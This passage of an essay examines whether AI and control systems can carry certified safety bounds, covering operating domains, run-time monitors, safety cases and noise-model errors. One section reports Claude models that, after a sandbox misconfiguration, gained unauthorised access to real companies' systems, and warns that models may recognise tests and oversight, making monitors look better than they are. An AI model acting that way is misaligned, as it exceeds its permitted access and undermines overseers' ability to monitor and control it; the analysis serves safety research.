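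Dickson also asks how anyone would know that the machine in front of them is the one described in the proof. It might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor, and the user of a chatbot has no way to check which system is answering over the internet. He concludes that such guarantees would need intensive, continuous physical inspections. Omohundro proposes tamper-sensing hardware, which would make some inspections unnecessary but would itself have to be trustworthy. This problem affects a failure bound of one in a million just as much as a proof that the system never fails.

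### Does a bound need a complete simulation?

Dickson's argument about biology assumes that a proof requires a precise simulation, which in turn requires precise initial conditions. To show how hard these are to measure, he cites a map of a cubic millimetre of human brain that Google scientists finished in 2024. The map covers about 57,000 cells and takes up 1.4 petabytes, so a map of a whole brain at the same resolution would need about a million times as much storage. One of the scientists thought a complete map was unlikely in the next few decades. Dickson complains that Dalrymple and colleagues deal with initial conditions only in a footnote.

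Omohundro points out that one can prove things about a system without simulating it. A mass $m$ on a frictionless spring of stiffness $k$ keeps its total energy forever:

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2$$

A mass on a spring of stiffness $k$ whose energy never exceeds $E$ can never move further than $\sqrt{2E/k}$ from the centre. This bound requires only an upper limit on the energy, not the exact starting position or speed. Supermartingale certificates work similarly for systems with noise, and the pendulum theorem covers a whole square of starting states, none of which has to be measured. Neither kind of guarantee therefore needs the complete data that Dickson demands.

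A commenter doubted that such neat simplifications exist for complex cognitive systems, and this doubt became the main sceptical argument in 2025. Dalrymple and colleagues want a world model that soundly overestimates what could happen. One comment on Ammann's reply calls it "risible" to claim that such a model could still give a useful bound. Another asks how anyone would soundly overestimate the range of human psychology.

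Dickson notes that a chatbot's developer can't know whether a reader will post an answer on social media, use it in a speech or email it to a stranger, and that even a true statement can mislead out of context. If the world model allows readers to do anything with an answer, the worst case for almost any answer includes serious harm, and the bound on the probability of harm is 1. To get a lower bound, the modeller has to rule out some human behaviour or limit its probability, which takes evidence about people. This is the most serious objection to probability bounds for general AI, because it implies that even a sound proof would give an uninformative result.

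When a bound depends on a model, monitoring the deployed system is useful because it can reveal that the world has stopped behaving like the model. According to the same sceptical comment, monitoring would be pointless if we really had a guarantee, but that is true only of an unconditional guarantee.

### Will AI help arrive in time?

Dickson expects AI to be useful for finding proofs, but doubts that it will help soon enough with models, specifications and measurements, which he considers the harder part. Tegmark and Omohundro had themselves worried that turning an AI's black-box knowledge into code might require artificial general intelligence, by which time it could be too late. Dickson describes such an AI as roughly equal to a human expert, and notes that human experts have already spent millions of hours on these modelling problems. He therefore expects major help only from superintelligence,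 if at all.

The argument that such guarantees will not reach the physical world underestimates what a very large number of expert-level AI systems could do. Dickson doubts that even several orders of magnitude more experts would make a decisive difference. That seems wrong for work limited by the supply of skilled labour, such as writing formal models of existing machines. Dickson's doubt is more plausible for questions that depend on slow experiments with cells or people.

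In 2024 Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to reach PhD level at proving theorems by 2026. AI has since become much better at formal proof, and language models can already write some verified software from formal specifications. This progress weakens Dickson's argument about timing in fields such as software, where people can often write down the model and the specification. It weakens the argument much less for biology or human behaviour, where he never regarded proof as the main obstacle. Omohundro also hopes that AI will translate textbooks and design rules into formal language. That could save an enormous amount of work, but formalising a textbook would not add any facts about toxicity to it.

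One commenter, who strongly supports verified code, thinks it feasible to prove that a program always behaves as specified, even under attack. Proving that the program will never harm other systems is far harder, even when those systems are also software. The program might send a series of apparently innocent requests that trigger an unknown bug in somebody's database server, so the proof would need a model of that server and every other system the program could reach. AI-written proofs are therefore more likely to make a power grid's software resistant to attack than to show that an AI agent with internet access is harmless. A further comment on Ammann's reply dismisses most of the programme as in its infancy or vaporware, but makes an exception for software security, the area ARIA later chose for its first applications.

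## The case for conditional claims within a stated operating domain

A proof that a power grid's software resists a listed set of attacks is useful even if nobody can prove that the whole grid is safe. A middle view treats a certified number as one premise in a wider argument. Engineers who take this view state an operating domain, the conditions under which the bound holds, and deal separately with the chance that the system leaves it. A delivery drone's domain might be winds of up to 10 metres per second, a payload under two kilograms and four working motors. ARIA's turn to cybersecurity, where threats are easier to list, fits this approach.

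Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, writes such a claim as

$$E, M \models P$$

The claim to prove is that the system $M$ has the property $P$ in every environment that satisfies the specification $E$. For the pendulum, $E$ includes the noise distribution.

The property should concern the whole system. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) names five main challenges in verifying systems that use machine learning, with a focus on autonomous and semi-autonomous vehicles: modelling the environment, specifying the requirements, modelling the system, building the computational engines, and designing systems that are correct by construction. Suppose a car's automatic brake relies on a network that detects obstacles. Stopping a metre short of a pedestrian is easy to define, even though nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Misreading a distant billboard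 does no harm, and missing a pedestrian in a single video frame may do none if the brake uses several frames. But the car can still crash if its brakes are slow, even when the network meets its own specification.

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) suggests proving a weaker claim when the real environment is hard to model, namely that a system acts correctly given the information it has. For example, one could prove that a self-driving car brakes whenever its map shows an obstacle. This proof requires no model of the street, but it doesn't cover the risk that the map is wrong.

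### Adding up the risk

A run-time monitor checks during operation whether the system is still in its domain, and a backup controller takes over if it isn't. The drone can then crash in three ways. It can fail inside the domain, leave the domain without a timely alarm, or leave with an alarm and crash under the backup controller. Hence

$$P(\text{crash}) \;\le\; p + e\,m + e\,b$$

where $p$ is the certified bound inside the domain, $e$ is the probability of leaving the domain during a flight, $m$ is the probability that the monitor then misses the exit or notices it too late, and $b$ is the probability that the backup fails after a timely alarm. With a perfect backup, the risk is at most the in-domain bound plus the probability of leaving the domain undetected.

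Here are some invented but plausible figures:

| Quantity | Value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| $p$, crash inside the domain | 1 in 1,000,000 | Proof |
| $e$, wind exceeds the limit | 1 in 100 | Weather records |
| $m$, monitor misses it | 1 in 50 | Tests in strong wind |
| $b$, backup landing fails | 1 in 200 | Tests in strong wind |

The chance of leaving the domain undetected is 1 in 5,000, which is 200 times the certified bound. The total is about 1 in 4,000. Tightening the certified bound to 1 in a billion would reduce the total by 0.4%, while halving the monitor's miss rate would reduce it by 40%.

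This arithmetic shows that the proof is rarely the weakest part, but it also provides the best argument for the middle view. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that the drone crashes at most once in 4,000 flights, an engineer would need about 12,000 flights without a crash. The proof covers ordinary flight, where failures are too rare to measure, so she only needs to test the monitor and the backup. To support each figure separately at the same confidence, she needs about 150 strong-wind trials without a miss for the monitor and 600 landings without a crash for the backup.

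The monitor's measured miss rate will be too low if the engineer tests the monitor with a steady fan but real gusts also shake the wind sensor.

### Monitors and backup controllers

The simplest monitor compares each new state with the model's prediction. If the software observes the full state, the difference is the disturbance. For the two-dimensional system certified at 93.3%, a single disturbance of twice the assumed limit shows that the noise model is wrong.

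Less obvious changes take longer to detect. One method is to bet against the noise model, starting with an imaginary dollar. At each step, the software bets half its money at even odds that the disturbance will be positive. The noise distribution in that system is symmetric, so the bet is fair. By the casino argument, if the model is right, the money has at most a 0.1% chance of ever reaching 1,000 dollars. But if a steady wind makes every disturbance positive, the money grows by half at each step and passes 1,000 dollars after 18 steps.

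An alarm set at 1,000 dollars therefore has a proven limit on false alarms, even over an unlimited run. Misses have no such limit because they happen when the noise model is wrong, so the model can't be used to bound their probability as it can for false alarms, which happen when it is right. If the wind pushes alternately left and right, this monitor loses a quarter of its money every two steps and never raises the alarm. Engineers can run many bets at once, but each detects only certain kinds of change, and all of them may miss an event that nobody foresaw. The value of $m$ has to come from tests or judgement.

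A backup controller is usually simpler and more cautious than the main one, but it still needs its own evidence, which must cover every state in which the alarm might sound. If the alarm takes 18 steps to sound, the backup has to recover from any state that 18 steps of steady wind can push the system into. Its assumptions must also hold outside the main domain, so a landing routine certified only for winds below 10 metres per second would be no use to this drone. Switching the system off isn't always safe either, since a pendulum falls when its motor stops.

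### Joining the parts in a safety case

A safety case joins these parts. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The drone's safety case would contain the four figures with their evidence. It would also need an argument that the table has no missing rows, such as a row for a drone that loses its satellite signal in calm weather.

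A safety case can also do without a certified number. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) concerns an AI system that developers train to be honest through debate. The argument has four claims: the system has become good at debating, a good debater in this setting is mostly honest, the system will not become much less honest during deployment, and the deployment context tolerates some errors. The last claim restricts the operating domain. A system that gives one wrong answer in a hundred may be acceptable as a research assistant, where a mistake wastes an afternoon, but not where one mistake could release a virus. The sketch also identifies research problems that must be solved before the argument is compelling.

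### Certifying a general agent in pieces

An open-ended agent has no single variable, such as wind speed, to monitor. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for the parts of the world that an agent demonstrably understands. It studies environments with finitely many states, where each action leads to each next state with a fixed probability. The agent receives sequences of goals, such as fetching a key and then opening a door. It has failure rate $\delta$ if its chance of success is always at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance.

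The first result rules out a universal guarantee. For any suboptimal agent and any $\delta$ below 1, some long enough combination of goals breaks the guarantee. Small losses could compound over such a sequence. For example, an agent that achieves 99% of the best possible success on each of 300 successive goals achieves only about 5% of the best possible success on the whole sequence.

The result covers only deterministic agents that act on the current state and goal alone, and it doesn't rule out a guarantee for tasks of limited length. It also concerns competence at every possible goal, whereas a safety specification may concern a single kind of harm.

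The second result certifies the agent's knowledge of single transitions. Suppose a stiff lock opens on 30% of attempts. An auditor offers the agent a choice between two goals: the lock opens exactly $r$ times in 100 attempts, or exactly $r+1$ times. The agent's first action reveals which goal it has chosen. An agent that knows the lock prefers the higher number up to $r = 29$ and the lower number from $r = 30$, and the switch implies an estimate of 30.2%. For a transition with true probability $P$ and $n$ attempts, Lu and colleagues prove that the error of a certified estimate is at most

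$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P)$$

With 100 attempts and a $\delta$ of 0.1, this is never more than about 3.7 percentage points.

The algorithm certifies a transition only if its true probability lies in the range that the agent's choices imply, so the auditor must already know the lock's true probability or have a good estimate of it from a simulator or logged data. If the transition is certified, she learns that the agent's choices reflect an accurate estimate of that probability, though she learns nothing new about the lock itself. She needs the outside knowledge because behaviour alone can't reveal what the agent knows. Lu and colleagues show how to take an agent that performs badly on a set of goals and construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour looks good.

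In one experiment, a maze with 625 states had a key and a door at certified transitions and a pen and paper at uncertified ones. The agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door by a near-optimal route, but it often got stuck in loops when its task was to write on the paper. The agent planned with explicit estimates of the transition probabilities, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work on a large neural network.

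Lu and colleagues describe their certificate as a "scoped audit". The certificate could help define an operating domain, since a planner could route tasks through certified transitions and stop where they end. But it certifies that the agent predicts accurately, not that it acts safely, and accurate predictions can also make an agent better at causing harm, such as by defeating a lock to commit a burglary.

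### What developers claim in practice

No frontier developer appears to have published a certified probability of harm for any of its models. OpenAI and Anthropic have instead published guidelines for safety cases and verbal ratings of risk.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment.

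The guidelines include safeguards similar to the drone's. A sandbox, an isolated computing environment, keeps the model in its domain. A live monitor watches for misaligned actions, and the backup is to pause the run. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that a second staff member writes a dissenting report on each safety case, and any senior reviewer can veto the run. OpenAI also wants a plan for pausing all affected runs if a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the safety case.

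A pause helps only if it comes in time. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false; otherwise, they are expected to pause the activity. An agent can do a lot of damage in an hour, so a slow response counts towards $m$ in the formula.

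Anthropic has had models leave their operating domain undetected. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which evaluators told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. The models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents but missed the fourth, which dated from January 2026 and was discovered only in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. Even a flawless proof about the models' behaviour inside the simulation would not have covered these incidents.

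Failures can also occur without a sandbox breach. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a long-running model that failed during limited internal use in ways existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations, added monitoring of whole action sequences, and then restored limited access.

Anthropic states its overall conclusions in words. In February 2026, it called the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". In May, it concluded that catastrophic risks from deploying Opus 4.8 "remain low given our current mitigations". In June, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated the model's alignment risk as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. ITmedia reported that the company's August report raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to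 "low".

That report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), has the structure of a safety case. It claims that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic hasn't noticed is "very unlikely", and that if such misalignment exists, safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm. The two claims fit together much as $e$ and $m$ do, but multiplying them requires putting numbers on the words, and those numbers would be judgements, not certified bounds. If "very unlikely" means 1% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the remaining risk is 0.4%. If they mean 5% and 50%, it is 2.5%, about six times higher.

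Outside reviewers have tested some of these judgements. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its rating of the risk from automated research as very low. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. For that review, METR saw a private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked the misalignment section less thoroughly in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, because they worked only from the company's internal report.

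A capable model can also make its monitors look better than they are. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic warned in the August report that models may be better than researchers believe at recognising tests and understanding how people oversee them. If so, a value of $m$ measured in tests could be far too low.

OpenAI has since put more emphasis on containment and monitoring. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training frontier models without live internet access while teams of OpenAI's strongest models try to break out of the sandbox. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported in December that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. For the first threshold,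 OpenAI wants the criteria to focus on whether people can still monitor the model, which it says gets harder as models become more capable.

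## Whether the bound survives a wrong noise model

The proof that bounded the drone's crash rate at one in a million flights assumed a probability distribution for the disturbances. Engineers fit such distributions to data collected mostly in ordinary conditions. Those data contain very little information about the extreme disturbances that tend to cause crashes.

### A small error in the noise

In the scalar system from earlier, $x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t + w_t$, the noise had a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.2, and the long-run chance of being outside the boundary at $|x| = 1$ was about 1.5 in 100,000 at any given step. If $\sigma$ is really 0.25, the boundary is 3.46 standard deviations of $x$ from the centre instead of 4.33, and the chance is about 53 in 100,000, so a 25% increase in the noise makes the risk about 36 times higher.

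An engineer would probably catch this error, because 50 measured disturbances are enough to estimate a standard deviation to within about 10%. The shape of the distribution is harder to check. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.174 on 99% of steps, and a gust with a standard deviation of 1 arrives on the other 1%. The overall variance is still 0.04, as in the original model, but the system is outside on about 3.8 steps in 1,000. A sample of 50 disturbances has a 61% chance of containing no gust, in which case the engineer would conclude that the noise was milder than she had assumed.

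| Noise | Variance | Chance of being outside at a given step |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, $\sigma = 0.2$ | 0.04 | 1.5 in 100,000 |
| Gaussian, $\sigma = 0.25$ | 0.0625 | 5.3 in 10,000 |
| Mild, with gusts on 1% of steps | 0.04 | 3.8 in 1,000 |

Such errors affect some certificates more than others. For the risk of leaving the interval within ten steps, the certificate $x^2$ gave a bound of 40% and $e^{6x^2}-1$ gave just under 1%. The first uses only the variance, so its 40% remains valid with the gusts. The second gives no useful ten-step bound in either case, because the average of $e^{6x^2}$ doubles at every step when $\sigma = 0.25$ and is infinite with the gusts.

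With gusts, the real ten-step risk is about 3%, three times the 1% bound that the tighter certificate proved for the original noise. With the larger Gaussian noise, the real risk is at most about 0.5%, so the 1% claim is still true, but only because the proof was so loose.

The certificates that reach 99.9999% also depend on the details of the noise. Badings and colleagues fix one noise distribution in their formal problem and assume that disturbances are bounded. Because their proof averages an exponential, an error about rare, bad disturbances affects the bound most.

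### Ambiguity sets and their floor

An engineer who doubts her noise model can ask for a bound that holds for every distribution in an ambiguity set. This set is usually a ball, which contains every distribution within some distance $\varepsilon$ of a nominal one. The bound then depends on how she measures distance.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It leads to a simple limit on what anyone can prove. Let $P$ be the nominal distribution, and pick a disturbance large enough to cause failure in one step. Now let

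$$Q = (1-\varepsilon)\,P + \varepsilon\,\delta_{\text{bad}},$$

which means that the noise follows $P$ except that, with probability $\varepsilon$, the bad disturbance arrives instead. $Q$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $P$, so it belongs to the ball. Under $Q$, the system fails on the first step with probability at least $\varepsilon$. No bound that holds for the whole ball can therefore be lower than $\varepsilon$, however good the controller or the proof.

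The supermartingale conditions give the same limit. Under $Q$, the certificate's expected value after one step is at least $\varepsilon/(1-p)$. The conditions require this to be no greater than the certificate's starting value, which is at most 1, so the failure bound $1-p$ can't be smaller than $\varepsilon$. To certify a failure probability of one in a million, the engineer has to know the noise distribution to within one part in a million.

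The floor is lower if physics rules out any single disturbance that could cause a failure. If a failure takes three bad disturbances in a row, the same argument gives only about $\varepsilon^3$ for the first three steps. But the bound then depends on the claimed physical limit, which also needs evidence.

Total variation is also crude, because it treats a slightly larger disturbance as no closer to the original than an enormous one. The Wasserstein distance takes into account how far the probability has to move. One common version is

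$$W_2(P, Q) = \sqrt{\min\, \mathbb{E}\,|w - w'|^2},$$

where $w$ follows $P$, $w'$ follows $Q$, and the minimum is over all ways of pairing the two. Suppose the engineer wants a ball around the Gaussian with $\sigma = 0.2$ that also includes the one with $\sigma = 0.25$. In total variation the radius has to be about 0.11, so no worst-case failure bound can be below 11%. In Wasserstein distance the radius is 0.05, and the worst distribution in the ball pushes the system from 0 out of bounds in one step with a probability of about 1.3%. That is far better, but the larger Gaussian itself would do so with a probability of only 0.006%. The ball contains much nastier distributions than the one she was worried about.

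In *Efficient Strategy Synthesis for Switched Stochastic Systems with Distributional Uncertainty*, Gracia, Boskos and colleagues (2022) measured this loss on a simulated vehicle. The vehicle chooses one of eight directions at each step and has to reach a target within 40 steps without hitting an obstacle. Its controller is a table instead of a neural network. The software divides the space into a finite abstraction of 1,600 cells and computes a lower and an upper bound on the probability of success from each cell. Both bounds hold for every noise distribution in a Wasserstein ball centred on ten sampled disturbances.

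| Radius of the ball | Average gap between the lower and upper bounds |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.05 |
| 0.010 | 0.18 |
| 0.015 | 0.33 |

Widening the ball lowered the guaranteed probability of success by an average of 28 percentage points, even though the upper bounds were the same for all three radii and the vehicle's optimal strategy hardly changed. The largest radius allows for a very large error, since it is somewhat bigger than the standard deviation of the noise, which is about 0.011 in one direction and 0.005 in the other. The method of proof also matters, since a simpler abstraction had an average gap of 0.83 even at the smallest radius.

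In another experiment, Gracia and colleagues chose a ball that included Gaussian noise with 1.7 times the nominal variance. The average gap was 0.13, although nearly every simulated run with noise from the edge of the ball succeeded. Such runs can expose a software mistake, but they can't show that real noise lies inside the ball, because the simulations only used noise from the ball.

The radius is the weak point of the approach. Gracia and colleagues treat it as a tuning parameter in the experiments with sampled noise, and ten samples could hardly justify a small radius. Some theorems derive a radius from data, but only under certain conditions. The one in *Distributionally Robust Planning with $\mathcal{L}_1$ Adaptive Control* (2026) requires independent samples from a distribution with light tails, meaning that extreme values must be very rare. An engineer worried about gusts would have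 to assume that extreme gusts are very rare before using it.

Ambiguity sets can still be practical on larger machines. *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (Cherenson, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a Wasserstein set to decide when a vehicle should switch from its fast controller to a certified backup. At each decision, the software compares the failure rate in sampled runs with a threshold adjusted for the size of the set. The paper tests the method on models of a simple vehicle, a racing car and a fighter jet. The computation stays manageable because the software searches over only one number, the switching time, but someone still has to choose the radius of the set.

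### How much data a small probability takes

The obvious way to justify a smaller radius, or to do without a noise model altogether, is to collect more data. For very small probabilities this quickly becomes impractical. If a system fails with probability $p$ on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. To claim a failure rate below $p$ with 95% confidence, an engineer needs that chance to be at most 5%, so

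$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln 20}{p} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{p}.$$

The three million miles for the self-driving car and the 12,000 flights for the drone come from this rule. If one trial fails, the requirement rises to about $4.7/p$ trials. A common target for flight-critical aircraft systems is one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Testing that claim would take three billion flights without a failure, or about 3.4 million years of flying time.

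Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical methods can't quantify reliability at the level that life-critical software needs. They also found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling rate of failures as programmers fix bugs, still require excessive testing. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar argument about ultra-high dependability that year. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

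According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at its strictest safety level, but another part of the standard acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

The $3/p$ rule is also optimistic because it assumes independent trials of an unchanging system. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that tests support a reliability claim only for the version of the software that the engineers tested. A company that retrains its neural controller every month would have to restart its test count each time, unless it could argue that the new version was at least as safe. The same document describes a way to reduce the testing by starting from high prior confidence, but that confidence needs its own justification.

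Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, add that the records may leave out the most important information. They consider a safety monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. In their example, a log of 50,000 decisions contains four errors, of which two are needless interventions and two are missed dangers. A cruder log would record only the number of errors, so a reader couldn't tell how many were missed dangers. They show that such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an assessor tries to use them conservatively. They also call the assumption that decisions are independent approximate at best, since one decision affects the next. If each encounter with a pedestrian lasts for 20 successive decisions, 50,000 decisions may amount to only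 2,500 separate encounters.

A proof does change which data an engineer needs. She can measure disturbances instead of waiting for crashes, and disturbances occur at every step. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, assume that she knows the equations of motion exactly but has only samples of the noise. Their software looks for a certificate with $m$ adjustable parameters that satisfies the safety condition for every sampled disturbance. If it finds one, then with confidence $1-\delta$ the chance of leaving the certified region is at most $\varepsilon$ per step, provided that the number of samples is at least

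$$M = \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + m\right).$$

With 20 parameters and 95% confidence, this comes to $46/\varepsilon$ samples, about 15 times as many as the testing rule requires for the same probability. But recording a sample takes far less time than running a mission. For one in a million per step, the engineer needs 46 million disturbances, which she could record in under four weeks at the pendulum's time step of 0.05 seconds. For one in a million over a thousand steps, she needs $\varepsilon$ to be about one in a billion, and the recording takes 73 years.

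Another method in the same paper requires the safety condition to hold only on average, which is easier to satisfy. The number of samples then grows with the square of the desired precision, so a precision of one in a million takes trillions of samples. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) extends the approach to an unlimited horizon, again with known dynamics. These methods do not require guessing the shape of the noise, but they still assume that each disturbance is an independent draw from one fixed distribution, so four weeks of recording in summer would not support a bound for winter.

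### What a monitor can detect

If the distribution does change, a monitor might notice before anything goes wrong. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) uses the betting method from the previous section, but bets against the certificate instead of the noise model. The monitor wins a bet when the certificate's value changes by more than the proof allows on average. The paper limits false alarms to 5%, so the alarm sounds when the monitor's money has grown twentyfold.

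Their experiments mostly changed the dynamics, but a wrong noise model can violate the same condition. In one experiment, they weakened a controller's feedback by 5%, which violated the condition at every step, but the three versions of the monitor raised an alarm in only 12 to 19 of 50 runs. With feedback weakened by 20%, all three raised an alarm in every run, after a median of between 1,349 and 2,264 observations. Small violations take so long to detect because the number of observations that guarantees detection grows with the inverse square of the violation's size.

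Giacobbe and colleagues also changed the dynamics of systems whose neural controllers and certificates came from Badings and colleagues. Across 48 settings, the best monitor raised an alarm in 43% of runs and the other two in about 11%. The best one gives more weight to past observations from nearby states, which helps when the certificate fails in only part of the space. An alarm in these experiments means that the proof no longer applies, but the controller may still succeed. The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the proof applies, because the monitor may not have collected enough data.

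### Learned world models

An engineer can measure the pendulum's noise by recording the state, computing the next state from the equations, and subtracting that prediction from what happened. But a learned world model, in which a neural network predicts the consequences of actions, has no separate noise term. The network may output a probability distribution over what comes next, but its spread mixes real randomness with whatever the network failed to learn. Errors from these gaps don't behave like independent draws, because a network that misjudges braking on wet roads will misjudge it every time the road is wet.

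A noise model can get a good prediction score and still badly understate the risk of an accident. One standard score is the log loss, the average of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the model assigned to what happened. Suppose an accident happens once in 100,000 steps and the model assigns it a probability of one in a billion. The model understates the risk by a factor of 10,000, but this error adds less than 0.0001 to its log loss. Nobody could detect such a small error from the score, because some of the loss comes from real randomness and nobody knows exactly how much.

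*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 163 works and concludes that safety can't be inferred from predictive accuracy alone. One reason is that a planner searches for actions with good predicted outcomes, so it may select those for which the model is too optimistic. Suppose a model is right about 999 plans out of 1,000 and predicts a quick, safe result for the last one, but that plan causes harm half the time. Choosing plans at random would lead to harm from the model's error in 0.05% of cases. A planner that always picks the plan with the best predicted outcome could choose the bad one every time and cause harm in 50% of cases.

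Some world models learn only what they need to estimate the reward, so they may represent two situations identically even though one contains a hazard that the reward ignores. Wang and colleagues also describe a robot whose model loses track of an obstacle hidden from view. The model predicts a clear path, the planner chooses it, and the robot has no time to stop. The model's average prediction error could still be tiny. Wang and colleagues propose counting an error as decision-critical if it changes a decision that matters for safety, such as which plan looks safest.

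This makes it hard to choose an ambiguity set for a learned model. An engineer would need to know how wrong the model can be in the situations the planner will select, but a test on ordinary data measures the error in other situations. If the model could be off by 1% in total variation in a situation where one bad event means failure, then by the floor argument no worst-case bound can be below 1%. The Bayesian proposal to use many theories instead of one model would help if one of the theories were right about those situations.

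Learned world models can still be useful for safety. Wang and colleagues distinguish evidence about predictions, plans, behaviour and long-term operation, and a proof based on a world model could be part of that evidence. But a proof that an agent causes harm in at most one case in a million would be misleadingly precise if it relied on a network with an unknown error of perhaps 1%.

### Comparing certified bounds with observed failures

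The most direct way to settle the dispute is to run certified systems in the real world and count how often they fail. The neural controller results described so far come from simulations. A simulation that draws its disturbances from the distribution assumed in the proof can't show that this distribution is wrong.

A small number of runs on real machines could refute a bound. If a controller really fails at most once in a million runs, the chance of seeing any failure in the first 1,000 runs is at most 0.1%, so one failure would be strong evidence against the model. Confirming the bound for one controller would take three million runs. Engineers could instead pool their results, for example by running 300 certified systems 10,000 times each. If none failed, they could be 95% confident that the average failure rate was below one in a million. They would learn a lot about the method but less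 about any particular system, because an average that low could still include one system that fails once in 10,000 runs.

Backup controllers would make failures harder to count. As Salako and Muhammad point out, a safe outcome after a car brakes doesn't show that braking was necessary. Somebody would have to work out what would have happened without braking, usually with a simulation that relies on its own assumptions. Small, cheap machines that can fail harmlessly, such as pendulums, can be tested without a backup, which avoids this problem.

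A useful experiment would certify controllers for the same kind of pendulum at 90%, 99%, 99.9% and 99.9999%, and run each several thousand times. If the observed failure rate levelled off at 0.5% however high the certified figure went, engineers would know roughly where the noise model stops being good enough. An open-ended agent's tasks and surroundings keep changing, which makes repeated runs harder to arrange, so a good result for pendulums would transfer to it only in part.

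## Whether the bound survives a long deployment

Even if the noise model is exactly right, a small risk at every step adds up over a long run. The scalar system $x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t + w_t$, with noise of standard deviation 0.2, is outside its boundary at $|x| = 1$ on about 1.5 steps in 100,000. That hardly matters over ten steps, but at the pendulum's rate of 20 steps per second, the system takes 100,000 steps in about 83 minutes.

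### How a risk per step adds up

Let $A_t$ be the event that the system fails at step $t$, and suppose each such event has a probability of at most $p$. The probability that at least one of them happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities:

$$\mathbb{P}(A_1 \text{ or } A_2 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } A_N) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbb{P}(A_t) \;\le\; Np$$

This is the union bound, and it holds however the failures depend on each other. For the scalar system it gives 1.5% over 1,000 steps. Over 100,000 steps it exceeds 100%, so it is uninformative.

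A sharper bound uses the hazard, which is the chance of failing at the next step for a system that has not failed yet. If the hazard is at most $p$ whatever has happened so far, the system survives each step with probability at least $1-p$, and so

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{failure within } N \text{ steps}) \;\le\; 1-(1-p)^N.$$

If the hazard is exactly $p$ at every step, the two sides are equal, and failure becomes more likely than not after about $0.69/p$ steps. The scalar system comes close to this case because its failures hardly cluster. After a step outside the boundary, the next step is also outside only about 1% of the time.

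| Steps | Time at 20 steps per second | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 seconds | 1.5% |
| 47,000 | 39 minutes | 50% |
| 100,000 | 83 minutes | 77% |
| 1,000,000 | 14 hours | over 99.999% |

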